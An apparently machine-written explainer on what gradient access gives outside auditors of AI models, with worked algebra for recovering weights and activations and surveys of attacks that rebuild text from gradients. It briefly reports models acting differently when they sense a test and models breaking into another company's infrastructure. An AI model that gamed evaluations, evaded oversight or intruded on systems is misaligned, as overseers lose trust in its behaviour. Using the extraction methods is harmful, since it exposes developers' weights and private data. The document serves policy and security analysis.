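# What Gradient Access Reveals About a Model's Weights and Training Data

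## What gradient access is, who asks for it and what it could give away

Gradient access is permission for an auditor to obtain the gradients of a proprietary AI model, or results computed from them. An auditor here is a person or organization outside the developer, private or governmental, that examines a model and reports on it. A gradient is a list of derivatives, each giving the rate at which some quantity, usually the model's error, would change if one number in the model or its input changed slightly. Developers compute gradients constantly because training depends on them, but they rarely share them with outsiders, partly because they worry that the gradients could reveal the model itself or its training data.

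### Weights, loss and the two gradients

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and a large language model has billions of them. The model turns each token of a text (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers, called the token's embedding. It passes these lists through successive layers of weights and produces a score for every token that could come next. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong those scores were. It is low if the model gave a high probability to the token that did come next, and high if it didn't.

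Training adjusts a model's weights to lower the loss, and backpropagation computes which way to move each weight. The training program runs the model forward on an example, keeps the intermediate values (the activations), and computes the loss. It then applies the chain rule from the last layer back to the first. At each layer, it has the derivative of the loss with respect to that layer's output, called the backpropagated error. It uses this to compute the derivatives with respect to the layer's weights and input. The derivative with respect to the input is the backpropagated error for the previous layer.

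The derivatives for all the weights together make up the parameter gradient, one number per weight. The training program moves the weights a small step against it and goes on to the next examples. What arrives at the bottom of the backward pass, at the embeddings, is the input gradient: how the loss would change if the text changed. (An auditor may prefer to differentiate an output, say the score of one particular token, in place of the loss. The procedure is the same.)

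People say "the gradient" for both, which causes a lot of confusion, so here is an example small enough to work out by hand. The model takes two input numbers and produces three outputs. Its six weights form three rows, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). For the input (1, 2), the outputs are 1, 2 and 3. If the right answers are 0, 2 and 5, the errors (output minus target) are 1, 0 and −2. Taking the loss as half the sum of the squared errors gives 2.5.

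- **Parameter gradient.** The derivative for each weight is the error at its output times the number at its input. That gives six numbers, in rows (1, 2), (0, 0) and (−2, −4).
- **Input gradient.** The derivative for each input is the sum, over the three outputs, of the error times the connecting weight. That gives two numbers, (−1, −2).

As a check, raising the first input from 1 to 1.01 lowers the loss from 2.5 to about 2.49, as the −1 predicts.

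In the toy case, the parameter gradient was computed from errors and inputs, and the input gradient from errors and weights. This suggests that the first may reveal more about the inputs and the second more about the weights, although deeper networks mix these ingredients. The two gradients also differ greatly in length at realistic sizes. For a model with 7 billion weights, the parameter gradient has 7 billion entries regardless of prompt length, while the input gradient for a 1,000-token prompt, with 4,096 numbers per embedding, has about 4 million.

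Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on chosen data, and like other training it uses parameter gradients. Often the developer leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a LoRA adapter, a pair of small, low-rank matrices whose product the model adds to a weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 trainable numbers, while the full matrix has 16.8 million. Under fine-tuning access, the auditor picks the data, and the developer's servers compute the parameter gradients and apply them. The auditor then queries the changed model and may or may not receive its weights. The auditor therefore uses parameter gradients without necessarily seeing them.

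### The two secrets

Developers guard a model's weights because anyone with a copy can run the model, remove its safeguards and avoid the cost of training it. They also guard the training data because detailed disclosure could let competitors copy their curation and safety training methods and let adversaries exploit those methods, as *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out.

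### What auditors want gradients for

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the general case for looking inside a model. An auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues argue that this makes such testing unreliable for the failures that ordinary test sets miss, such as jailbreaks and backdoors. The auditor also cannot study the model separately from the filters around it. And a developer who knows the tests can patch the model's behaviour on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

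Gradients help most directly with searching for prompts that produce a forbidden answer. Without them, a tester tries a prompt, reads the reply and tries another. With the input gradient, a program can estimate which replacement tokens at each position in the prompt would make the forbidden answer more likely. It then runs the best candidates through the model, keeps the one that works best and repeats. This is better than guessing, but the program still has to test candidates because tokens are discrete and the gradient can only narrow the choices.

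The same input gradient is also used to attribute an output to parts of the input. An auditor investigating an automated loan refusal might check whether the score was sensitive to the applicant's postcode. A large derivative with respect to the postcode would justify a closer look, but it would not prove that the postcode decided the case, because a derivative describes only the effect of small changes around one input.

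Backdoors are harder to find. They are behaviours that stay dormant until a particular trigger appears in the input, and a tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to type it by accident. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on backdoors and secret loyalties, argues that white-box methods can often detect backdoors that black-box testing misses, but that both face serious difficulties. A tester with gradient access can search for the trigger as they would for a jailbreak. But one of the works the paper cites relies on simple probes, which read activations, so the paper's argument supports looking inside the model more than it supports using gradients in particular.

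Attributing behaviour to training data requires parameter gradients. Roughly, the method compares the gradient for a troubling output with the gradients for individual training examples. If an example's gradient points the same way as the output's, training on that example would have pushed the model towards that output. An auditor could use this to learn whether a bad behaviour came from a few documents or from a whole stage of training. But somebody has to run the computation over the training data, so such a request involves both the secret weights and the secret data.

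Fine-tuning can show whether a model that refuses a dangerous task is unable to do it or merely trained not to, which prompting does not settle. Casper and colleagues recommend fine-tuning for looking for harmful dormant capabilities, and Charnock and colleagues say it gives a more reliable upper bound on what a model can do.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Auditors and developers take their terms for levels of access from software testing. In their January 2026 taxonomy, Charnock and colleagues define the levels as follows.

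| Level | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Query the model and read its outputs, sometimes with its written reasoning; this can include earlier checkpoints or a version without harmlessness training |
| Grey-box | See some internals, such as token probabilities, embeddings and activations; fine-tune on custom data |
| White-box | View and change activations; obtain gradients; fine-tune with a custom loss function |

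They count fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access and gradients as white-box access, though their prose is looser and mentions fine-tuning under white-box too. Two years earlier, Casper and colleagues had excluded fine-tuning from grey-box access. Casper and colleagues also describe a "de facto white-box" arrangement in which the auditor can run any process on the model, including computing gradients and fine-tuning, but cannot copy its weights.

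These labels are hard to use when deciding on a request because they treat "gradients" as a single entry. Charnock and colleagues describe it as access to training signals, which sounds like the parameter gradient, but the attack algorithms that Casper and colleagues want gradients for mostly need the input gradient. Charnock and colleagues also warn that access to activations and gradients could help an evaluator recover parameters or even weights, but how much it helps depends on which gradient the evaluator gets and how often, which the labels don't specify.

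### What auditors receive in late 2026

Evaluators mostly get an interface for sending prompts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed practice as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only this black-box access, with anything deeper "highly limited". *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that testing model checkpoints through an API was still the usual arrangement by September 2026. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy complains in *Evaluation Awareness* that even the best-known testers, including the US government's centre, lack the time and model access for rigorous work.

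AI companies have begun giving outside evaluators more access, though little of it has involved gradients. In March 2026 the evaluation organisation METR placed one staff member at Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the company's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. In July and August METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into another company's infrastructure. Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators could not even query the model involved. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host evaluators with employee-like access. Charnock and colleagues propose giving these evaluators the same access as senior alignment researchers, which would presumably include gradients wherever those researchers use them.

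In August, the auditing institute AVERI tested a Gemini model inside a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated environment that hid the test prompts from Google and the weights from AVERI. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the run, which consisted of prompts and graded answers. The technical report on the pilot adds that, to its authors' knowledge, no outside evaluator has ever received a frontier model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark.

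The most pointed argument for deeper access comes from *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), published in May by AVERI and Apollo Research, which itself evaluates frontier models. The paper argues that models increasingly notice when they are being tested and behave better when they do, so a clean result from black-box testing is weak evidence. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the written reasoning of the model o3. Removing passages in which the model speculated that it was in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Reading the reasoning isn't enough either, because a model may suspect a test without writing that down. In its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic found unwritten awareness of testing at a rate of 6.5%, against 0.8% for written awareness.

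This is good evidence that outsiders need more than prompts and replies, but weaker evidence that they need gradients. The experiments relied on editing reasoning and reading activations, and Apollo Research asks at minimum for raw reasoning, fine-tuning access, versions with reduced safeguards, the relevant tools, and activations. Little of this is white-box, despite the title. The January taxonomy counts raw reasoning and versions without harmlessness training as black-box access, and fine-tuning on custom data and viewing activations as grey-box. Apollo Research also wants external evaluators to have access equivalent to whatever a company's internal evaluations relied on, and it notes that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists gradients, "as appropriate", in its description of adequate access for in-house evaluators. Under this parity rule, if a company's own testers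 used gradients, outsiders would be entitled to something equivalent unless the company could show that outsiders didn't need it.

More auditors are on the way. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. On 3 December the White House published dates for the accord. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, according to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges remain voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish. None of the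 dated commitments it lists concerns what an auditor may see. From January 2028, an Illinois law signed in July will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance.

So companies and auditors will be negotiating access in some haste, and a request for "gradient access" is too vague to grant or refuse. The request has to specify whether the auditor wants the gradient with an entry per weight or the one with an entry per input number. It also has to specify whose data the developer will compute the gradient on. Auditors already know their own prompts, but a gradient computed on the developer's training examples may contain information they don't have. The request has to say whether the auditor will receive the full list of numbers, a single score, a ranking of documents, or only the replies of a fine-tuned model. Finally,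 it has to state how many queries the auditor may make, because an answer that reveals almost nothing on its own may reveal a great deal after a million repetitions.

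## Working out what a weight gradient reveals about activations and weights

A linear layer's parameter gradient combines the activations that entered the layer with the backpropagated error that returned to it. Anyone who holds the gradient can usually separate the two with a single division. Deriving equations for the weights then takes little more work, at least in a small network.

### Reading the input off the gradient

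Most of a language model's weights sit in linear layers. A linear layer multiplies its input x, a list of numbers, by a weight matrix W and adds a list of constants b, the bias. In symbols, y = Wx + b, and output number i is

yᵢ = Wᵢ₁x₁ + Wᵢ₂x₂ + … + bᵢ

Nudging the weight Wᵢⱼ moves yᵢ by xⱼ times the nudge and leaves every other output where it was. Nudging bᵢ moves yᵢ by the nudge itself. Write L for the loss and δᵢ for the backpropagated error at output i. The chain rule then gives

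∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = δᵢxⱼ and ∂L/∂bᵢ = δᵢ

So each entry of the weight gradient is an error times an input, δᵢxⱼ, and the full gradient is the outer product of δ and x. The bias gradient is δ itself, so it provides the δᵢ needed to recover the whole input: divide row i of the weight gradient by δᵢ, provided δᵢ isn't zero.

For example, let W have the rows (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, −1), let both biases be zero, and let the input be (2, 1, 3). The outputs are 4 and −2. If the target is (3, 0) and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, the error is (1, −2). The weight gradient then has the rows (2, 1, 3) and (−4, −2, −6). Dividing the top row by 1, or the bottom row by −2, recovers the input (2, 1, 3).

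*No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds on this identity to attack federated learning, in which participants keep their data and send only gradients or weight updates to a server. Many large language models omit the biases, which weakens the result slightly. Every row of the weight gradient is still a multiple of the input, so it reveals the input's direction but not its scale. An input of (4, 2, 6) with half the error would produce the same table.

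### Getting from activations to weights

An auditor gains nothing by recovering the text they sent. But the input to every layer above the bottom one is an activation produced by the developer's weights, and the errors at neighbouring layers are related through the weights between them.

Backpropagation passes the error down through a layer by adding up the rows of W, each multiplied by the error at its output. In the example, that is 1 × (1, 2, 0) − 2 × (0, 1, −1), or (1, 0, 2). If we add another linear layer below, joined to this one by a ReLU (which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero), the error passes through the ReLU unchanged because the activations 2, 1 and 3 are all positive. The lower layer's bias gradient is therefore (1, 0, 2).

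An auditor with the full gradient can see the error above W, (1, −2), and the error below it, (1, 0, 2). Together these give three linear equations for the six unknown weights. The error above W is the output minus the target, so the auditor can also add it to the target to get the output: (3, 0) + (1, −2) = (4, −2).

Because the auditor knows the output, they can choose a target that gives a more convenient error. They send the same input with the target (3, −2), which makes the error (1, 0). The lower layer's bias gradient is now 1 × (1, 2, 0) + 0 × (0, 1, −1), which is the top row of W. Subtracting the bias gradient from the first query gives (1, 2, 0) − (1, 0, 2) = (0, 2, −2), which is twice the bottom row. The auditor now has all six weights from two queries. They can also compute the output minus Wx to get the biases, which are (0, 0).

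The number of queries needed grows with the width of the layer. A layer with n inputs and m outputs has m × n weights, and each query gives n equations of this kind, so the auditor needs m queries whose errors are linearly independent. The auditor could also work upwards from known inputs to known outputs, which takes n queries with linearly independent inputs (one more if the biases are unknown). Combining the two methods doesn't reduce the number of queries below the smaller of these two numbers. With the biases known, k queries leave (m − k)(n − k) degrees of freedom in the weights, which reaches zero only when k equals m or n.

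Determining the 16.8 million weights in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes at least 4,096 queries. A full gradient covers every layer at once, so under these ideal conditions a deep network takes no more queries than a shallow one of the same width. A limit of "a few thousand queries" may therefore be less cautious than it sounds.

The recovered weights are the developer's actual numbers. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is more than an outsider can get from the model's answers. Doubling the weights and bias that feed a ReLU neuron and halving the weights that lead out of it doesn't change the answers, and neither does reordering the neurons. Both change the gradient. The rescaling halves the entries for the incoming weights and doubles those for the outgoing weights, and the reordering moves entries, because each one belongs to a particular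 weight.

### What changes in a transformer

A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, applies the same matrix to every token, so the matrix's weight gradient is a sum of outer products, one per token. Suppose a second token reaches the toy layer with input (0, 1, 1) and error (1, 0). This token's weight gradient has rows (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0). The auditor receives the summed weight gradient, with rows (2, 2, 4) and (−4, −2, −6), and a bias gradient of (2, −2).

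Dividing the top row now gives (1, 1, 2), the average of the two inputs. Dividing the bottom row still gives (2, 1, 3) exactly, because only one token had an error at that output. *Maximum Knowledge Orthogonality Reconstruction with Gradients in Federated Learning* (2023) derives a similar condition for batches of examples in a single-layer classifier, where the division works when exactly one example has the row's label.

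*DAGER* (2024), a paper on reconstructing text from gradients, shows that the gradient's rank, which is the smallest number of outer products that add up to it, can't exceed the number of tokens. If there are fewer tokens than the layer is wide, and the tokens' errors are linearly independent, the gradient reveals the set of all linear combinations of the tokens' activations, but not the individual activations.

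A low-rank matrix contains less information than its size suggests. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, but if its rank is T, only T × (8,192 − T) independent numbers determine them. That is 8,191 numbers for one token and about 7.2 million for 1,000 tokens, which is still less than half the number of entries.

Researchers have confirmed this structure on real transformers. The *DAGER* attack checks which vocabulary tokens fit the gradient and recovers whole batches of up to 128 text sequences from models including Llama 2. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) uses the same structure to reconstruct text from gradients of Gemma 3 4B. Both attacks use known weights to recover unknown text, whereas an auditor has the text and lacks the weights. The results therefore show that the structure holds in large models, but not that an auditor could use it to recover the weights.

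The auditor can avoid the sum by sending a single token, if the interface accepts one and adds no tokens of its own. The gradient at each linear layer then has rank one, and the auditor can read off each layer's activations up to scale. But the gradient is exactly zero for the query and key matrices, which score how much one token should draw on another, because a lone token receives all the attention weight whatever those matrices contain. To learn about them, the auditor needs at least two tokens, and the equations then involve products of unknown weights.

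Knowing the activations also helps to separate the sum into each token's contribution. If the auditor already knew that the two inputs above were (2, 1, 3) and (0, 1, 1), they could write the top row, (2, 2, 4), as 1 times the first input plus 1 times the second, and the bottom row as −2 times the first plus 0 times the second. These multipliers are the tokens' errors. This is feasible at the bottom of the model because one-token prompts reveal each token's embedding up to scale. Higher up, a token's activation depends on the tokens before it, so the auditor would have to work it out again for each prompt.

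Several other parts of a transformer complicate the equations:

- Normalisation rescales each token's activations to a standard size before a layer uses them. Stretching a list that the model will rescale anyway has almost no effect, so almost no error comes back along that direction. Each token therefore leaves a gap in the equations, which other prompts can fill.
- Most transformers use smooth activation functions in place of the ReLU. These multiply the returning error by their slope, which the auditor has to infer from the activations. (A ReLU has its own problem: a neuron that outputs zero returns no error.)
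- Skip connections carry activations around a block of layers, so the error at a given point is a sum over several routes.

Expert routing makes coverage harder. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called the router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. According to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026), Mistral Large 4 has 1 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. A one-token prompt would therefore leave about 951 billion entries of the gradient at zero. The auditor would have to find enough prompts that reach each expert. Mistral has since released the weights, so anyone with the hardware could check how much harder routing makes recovery at full scale.

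The zeros also show which experts the router chose. Each chosen expert scored higher than the ones left out, which constrains the router's weights. Expert choices also reveal text. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages from each token's expert selections alone. That doesn't matter when the auditor wrote the prompt, and summing a gradient over a long prompt mixes the tokens' choices together. But a developer shouldn't treat a per-expert summary as harmless when the text is someone else's.

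#### Rounding, noise and batching

Rounding is the obstacle people mention most often. Bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, keeps only two or three significant digits, and solving thousands of equations together can magnify small errors. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), which recovers small networks one layer at a time from their outputs, found that an error of about one in a million at one layer compounds in later layers. It reduces the error with a refinement step that doubles the number of correct bits.

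A full parameter gradient avoids part of this problem by giving the auditor activations and errors at every layer directly, so mistakes from lower layers don't carry upward. The auditor can also send more prompts than the minimum and find the weights that best fit all the answers.

Deliberate noise is a more serious defence, but a developer who tests it only against an exact method can overrate it. Kalikman and colleagues found that *DAGER*, an exact method, recovered almost nothing under added noise. Their own method, which searches for the text that best fits a noisy gradient, still scored above 70% on a measure of token overlap at noise levels up to 0.001.

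A developer might instead return only gradients averaged over a minimum number of examples. Diana and colleagues show that dividing an averaged gradient gives a weighted mixture of the inputs. But an auditor who chooses the batch can fill it with copies of one example, so the average is that example's gradient. If the developer rejects duplicates, the auditor can send two batches that differ by one example and subtract one result from the other. A minimum batch size therefore protects little unless the developer also limits how much batches can overlap.

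### What researchers have recovered so far

The two-query recovery above is exact, but it uses a very small network. There is much less published evidence for recovering weights from parameter gradients than the algebra might lead readers to expect.

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists "direct gradient theft" as a type of attack in which the attacker searches for weights that would produce the same gradients as the target. The survey cites two works that recover parameters this way but gives no result for a large language model. The attack mainly applies to collaborative training, but participants in ordinary federated learning already receive the weights, so they would gain little from it.

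Split federated learning is closer to an auditor's position, because the server keeps part of the model hidden. Participants run the lower layers, send activations to the server and receive errors back. Li, Rakin and colleagues (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning*, used gradients to make a working copy of the hidden part of VGG-11, a small image classifier. With five layers on the server, the copy was over 90% accurate, less than two percentage points below the original. But the attack copied only a few layers, and similar accuracy doesn't show that the weights were recovered, because networks with quite different weights can be equally accurate.

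Biswas and colleagues show that the gap between those two achievements can be large. They attacked small, fully connected networks and gave their method privileged information, including gradients, hidden activations and some of the true weights. In the deepest hidden layer of their largest synthetic network, the method found the weight directions of 51 to 57 neurons when the network used Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers without removing them. It found none when the network used ordinary ReLU. On two small networks, the finished copies agreed with the originals on 98.9% to 99.9% of fresh inputs. Agreement stayed high when the researchers withheld the true weights from one stage of the method, although the recovered signs became less accurate. On two image classifiers, agreement was 56% and 58%.

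#### The paper behind the warning about weights

Charnock and colleagues warn that activations and gradients could let an evaluator recover "even weights", and they cite a single paper for the claim about weights, *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues, 2021). That paper recovers the weights of only one small layer, and it doesn't use gradients.

The target models were text classifiers built on BERT, a public language model. Their developer had added one private linear layer, which turned BERT's final activations into a score for each class. The attacker could run BERT, so they knew what entered the private layer. They sent texts to the target, received log-probabilities, and solved linear equations for the layer's weights. They could recover the weights only up to a shift shared by all classes, because adding the same amount to every class's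 score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The attack worked perfectly when the developer had not changed BERT's own weights. For a sentiment classifier on the 768-wide version of BERT, 769 queries gave a copy that agreed with the target on every test input. The attacker only had to recover the private layer's 1,538 parameters, because it already had the other hundred million or so. These frozen targets were rather poor classifiers, with 75% accuracy on sentiment and 43% on a three-way task about whether one sentence follows from another.

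Fine-tuning BERT along with the private layer raised those accuracies to 91% and 83% but made the attack less effective, because the attacker's BERT no longer matched the target's. Agreement fell to 83% on sentiment and 44% on the three-way task, where guessing would agree about a third of the time. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues partly fixed this by training a copy on the target's answers and then solving for the last layer, though the second step added at most 4 percentage points of agreement over training alone. A proprietary frontier model has no public counterpart, so an attacker would start from an even worse position.

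So the citation establishes only that anyone who knows the inputs and outputs of a linear layer can solve for its weights, not that gradient access exposes a large model's weights. Even an auditor with grey-box access could do this if they could view the activations on both sides of a layer.

A parameter gradient can also put the auditor there, without a public encoder. At a language model's output layer, the error for each token is its predicted probability, minus 1 if it is the target. The auditor requests the layer's weight gradient twice, using the same prompt but different target tokens, and subtracts one gradient from the other. The difference is zero except in the two target tokens' rows, which contain the activations that entered the layer and their negatives. Dividing either gradient by the activations gives the errors, and therefore the probabilities.

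With two gradients from each of about 4,097 suitable prompts, an auditor could in principle solve for the whole output layer of a model 4,096 wide, which is about 410 million weights for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Rounding would make the solution approximate, particularly for tokens with tiny probabilities, and none of the works above attempts this. The output layer still looks like the most vulnerable part of the model, because only simple operations separate its weights from the model's output.

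### Comparing the forms of release

A developer doesn't have to return the full gradient. The table compares some alternatives. It assumes 16-bit numbers and, for entries that cover a single matrix, a size of 4,096 by 4,096.

| What the auditor receives | Numbers per query | Size | What a one-token prompt gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient of a trillion-parameter model | 1 trillion | 2 TB | Activations and errors throughout the model, and equations for the weights between them |
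| Gradient of one matrix | 16.8 million | 34 MB | The activations and errors at that matrix |
| Gradient of a rank-8 adapter on one matrix | 65,536 | 131 KB | Usually the same activations and errors |
| 4,096 random projections of the gradient | 4,096 | 8 KB | 4,096 equations for the gradient's entries |
| Norm of the gradient | 1 | 2 bytes | One equation |

The full gradient is as large as the model, so for a 2-terabyte model, sending it over a one-gigabit connection would take about four and a half hours. That size is not reliable protection, because a one-token gradient can be compressed. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it is the product of two lists of 4,096 numbers each, so whoever computes it can send the lists instead. If the whole model consisted of such matrices, the 2 terabytes would shrink to about 1 gigabyte.

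The full parameter gradient also includes the input gradient. The embedding table is one of the model's weight matrices, and for a token that occurs once in the prompt, the gradient of its row is the input gradient at that token. If the model also uses the table as its output layer, the row's gradient contains a second term. A developer who withholds input gradients for fear of extraction should also withhold full parameter gradients.

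Releasing the gradient of a single matrix is much safer if the matrix is in the middle of the model, because the auditor sees activations and errors at only one point and has no others to connect them to. The output layer is the exception, for the reason given above. The agreement needs to define "one layer", since engineers often use it to mean a whole transformer block, which contains several connected matrices and would again give the auditor equations relating them.

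Adapter gradients are less safe than they look, because they can be enough to reconstruct the full matrix's gradient. A LoRA adapter is a product BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. The gradient for B is the full gradient times A transposed, and the gradient for A is B transposed times the full gradient. Suppose the full gradient is the toy one, with rows (2, 1, 3) and (−4, −2, −6), and the adapter has rank one, with A = (1, 0, 0) and B = (1, 0). The auditor receives the left column, (2, −4), and the top row, (2, 1, 3). Multiplying the column by the row and dividing by the entry they share, 2, gives the full gradient.

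The same calculation works for a rank-8 adapter if the full gradient has rank 8 or less, which a prompt of up to eight tokens guarantees. It fails only in special cases, but one of them is common. Developers usually start B at zero, which makes the gradient for A zero too, so the auditor gets only half of what they need until training has moved B. *DAGER* reports that its text reconstruction also works on LoRA gradients. These results don't cover what the weight changes from a finished fine-tuning run reveal.

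With random projections, the developer multiplies the gradient by a set of random directions and returns only the sums. The one-token gradient of a single matrix has 8,191 free numbers, so 4,096 projections can't determine it. But if the developer draws new directions for each query, the auditor can repeat the prompt a few times and collect enough equations to solve for the gradient. If the directions are fixed, repeating the prompt adds no new equations, and keeping the directions secret makes the sums harder to interpret.

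The norm, the gradient's overall length, reveals the least. In the toy example it is the square root of 70, about 8.4, which equals the length of the error times the length of the input. A 16-bit norm carries at most 16 bits, so copying a trillion 16-bit weights exactly would take around a trillion norms, or somewhat fewer if the weights can be compressed. A working copy might take far fewer, because it only has to give similar answers and the auditor will usually have the model's answers as well.

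## Checking whose data the gradient was computed on: why attacks from federated learning mostly do not carry over

Most published attacks on gradients use known weights to recover unknown text, the reverse of the auditor's task in the previous section. These attacks come from federated learning, and some recover private text almost word for word, so a developer could plausibly cite them when refusing an auditor. Whether they justify a refusal depends on whose text was used to compute the gradient.

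### Who sends what in federated learning

Wang and Li, in *Data Reconstruction and Protection in Federated Learning for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, give the example of hospitals that want to fine-tune a language model together without sharing their patients' records. A server sends every hospital the current weights. Each hospital computes a parameter gradient on a batch of its own records and sends it to the server, which averages the gradients, moves the weights a step against the average, and starts the next round.

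Gradient inversion means reconstructing a hospital's records from its gradient. The usual attacker is the server, which researchers call "honest but curious" because it follows the protocol but studies what it receives. It knows the architecture and the current weights because it sent them out. Kalikman and colleagues also assume that it knows how many texts are in the batch and how long each one is, but not the labels or the gradient of the embedding table. Other papers assume a malicious server, which alters the weights before sending them so that the returning gradients reveal more.

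### Guessing the data and correcting the guess

Zhu, Liu and Han set the pattern for these attacks in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019). The method works as follows:

1. Make up a random input and a random label.
2. Run them through the model and compute their gradient.
3. Measure the distance between this gradient and the one the participant sent.
4. Differentiate that distance with respect to the made-up input and label, and move both a little in the direction that shrinks it.
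5. Repeat until the gradients match.

Take a model that multiplies its input by a weight of 1 and adds a bias of 0. A participant has the input 3 and the target 2, so the output is 3 and the error is 1. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is 3 for the weight and 1 for the bias. To keep the example short, suppose the server knows the target and only needs the input. It guesses 2.5, which would give an error of 0.5 and a gradient of (1.25, 0.5). The squared distance from (3, 1) is about 3.3, and raising the guess would reduce it. With a step size of 0.02, the next guesses are 2.73, 2.88 and 2.95, and they settle on 3. (Dividing 3 by 1 gives the answer at once, as in the previous section. Guessing is for networks and batches where no single division works.)

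Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, who propose a way of adding noise as a defence, still put the attacker's problem in this form:

x̂ = the x′ that minimises ‖∇L(w, x′) − g‖²

Here g is the gradient the attacker received, w is the model's weights and L is the loss. The reconstruction x̂ is the input whose gradient is closest to g. The attacker needs the weights to compute ∇L(w, x′) for each guess x′.

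Text is harder to recover than images because tokens can't be adjusted in small steps the way pixels can. The attacker instead adjusts embeddings and replaces each one with the nearest token at the end. This often produces the right words in the wrong order. LAMP, an attack from 2022, alternates between adjusting the embeddings and reordering the tokens, and uses a second language model to score how closely each order resembles real text.

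### Two objections from practice

Wang and Li found a mistake in the code behind these attacks. Training normally uses dropout, which sets a random fraction of the activations, often a tenth, to zero on each pass. Every implementation they discuss that has dropout layers computed the participant's gradient with dropout switched off. A real participant would compute it with dropout on, and the server wouldn't know which activations had been set to zero.

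Wang and Li corrected the mistake and reran LAMP on BERT-base, which has 110 million parameters. They measured the results with ROUGE-1, which scores the overlap in single words between two texts from 0 to 100. At a dropout rate of 0.1, the best score fell from 73.7 to 33.3 on one dataset and from 90 to 80 on another. They tested only a few random examples, so the sizes of these drops mean little, but the score fell on all four datasets.

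*Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (Feng, Chegne and colleagues, 2025; first presented in October 2024) answered much of this objection. Its attack, GRAB, estimates the missing activations and the text together, correcting both as it goes. On single short sentences with BERT-base and dropout on, it scored 87.7, compared with 76.9 when it ignored dropout. The difference was much larger on RoBERTa-large (355 million parameters), where estimating the missing activations raised the score from 7.1 to 74.1. GRAB's best recovery rate, 92.9%, comes from runs with dropout off. Raising the dropout rate isn't much of a defence, because the model stopped working altogether at 0.4.

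This dispute matters less for audits than for federated learning. A developer who computes gradients on a finished model would normally turn dropout off, and Wang and Li found that the attack was no less effective at a dropout rate of zero.

Their other objection is that participants in federated learning rarely send a raw gradient. In the standard procedure, each one trains for several steps and sends only the total change in its weights. LAMP recovered the sentence "julie felt hot" perfectly from a gradient but produced gibberish from a weight change. Wang and Li conclude that gradient inversion poses little threat to large language models in conventional federated learning.

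A newer attack undermines that conclusion. In *SOMP*, Li and Li (2026) attacked weight changes from GPT-2 after the participant had made ten passes over its data in batches of four, and still scored about 95 on ROUGE-1. Increasing the number of passes to twenty did not protect the text any better. Small learning rates probably explain this. If the weights barely move between steps, the total change is close to the sum of the gradients at the starting point, multiplied by the learning rate. Consistent with this, the score fell from 99.8 to about 95 as Li and Li raised the learning rate tenfold.

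### Testing tokens against the gradient

*DAGER* (2024) replaced guessing with a test for whether a given token was in the batch. The two-token gradient in the previous section had the rows (2, 2, 4) and (−4, −2, −6). In each row, the first two numbers add up to the third, and the same is true of any vector made by scaling and adding the rows. That includes the two inputs, (2, 1, 3) and (0, 1, 1), because the rows and the inputs span the same plane. A server that knows every token's embedding can therefore check the whole vocabulary. A token with the embedding (1, 2, 1) fails the test, so it wasn't in the batch.

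A wrong token can pass the test by chance, as (1, 0, 1) would. This happens easily with three numbers per embedding, because a plane spans two of the three dimensions. It almost never happens with 4,096 numbers per embedding and 100 tokens in the batch. But once the number of tokens in the batch reaches the layer's width, every embedding can pass and the test is useless.

The test gives the server a set of tokens, which it still has to arrange into sentences. To do this, the server runs possible openings through the first layer and applies the same test to the second layer's gradient. This is manageable for GPT-style models because the activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that point, so the server can build a sentence one token at a time. In a bidirectional model, one wrong token changes the activations at every position. Kalikman and colleagues calculate that two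 sequences of 16 tokens would leave about 10³⁵ arrangements to try.

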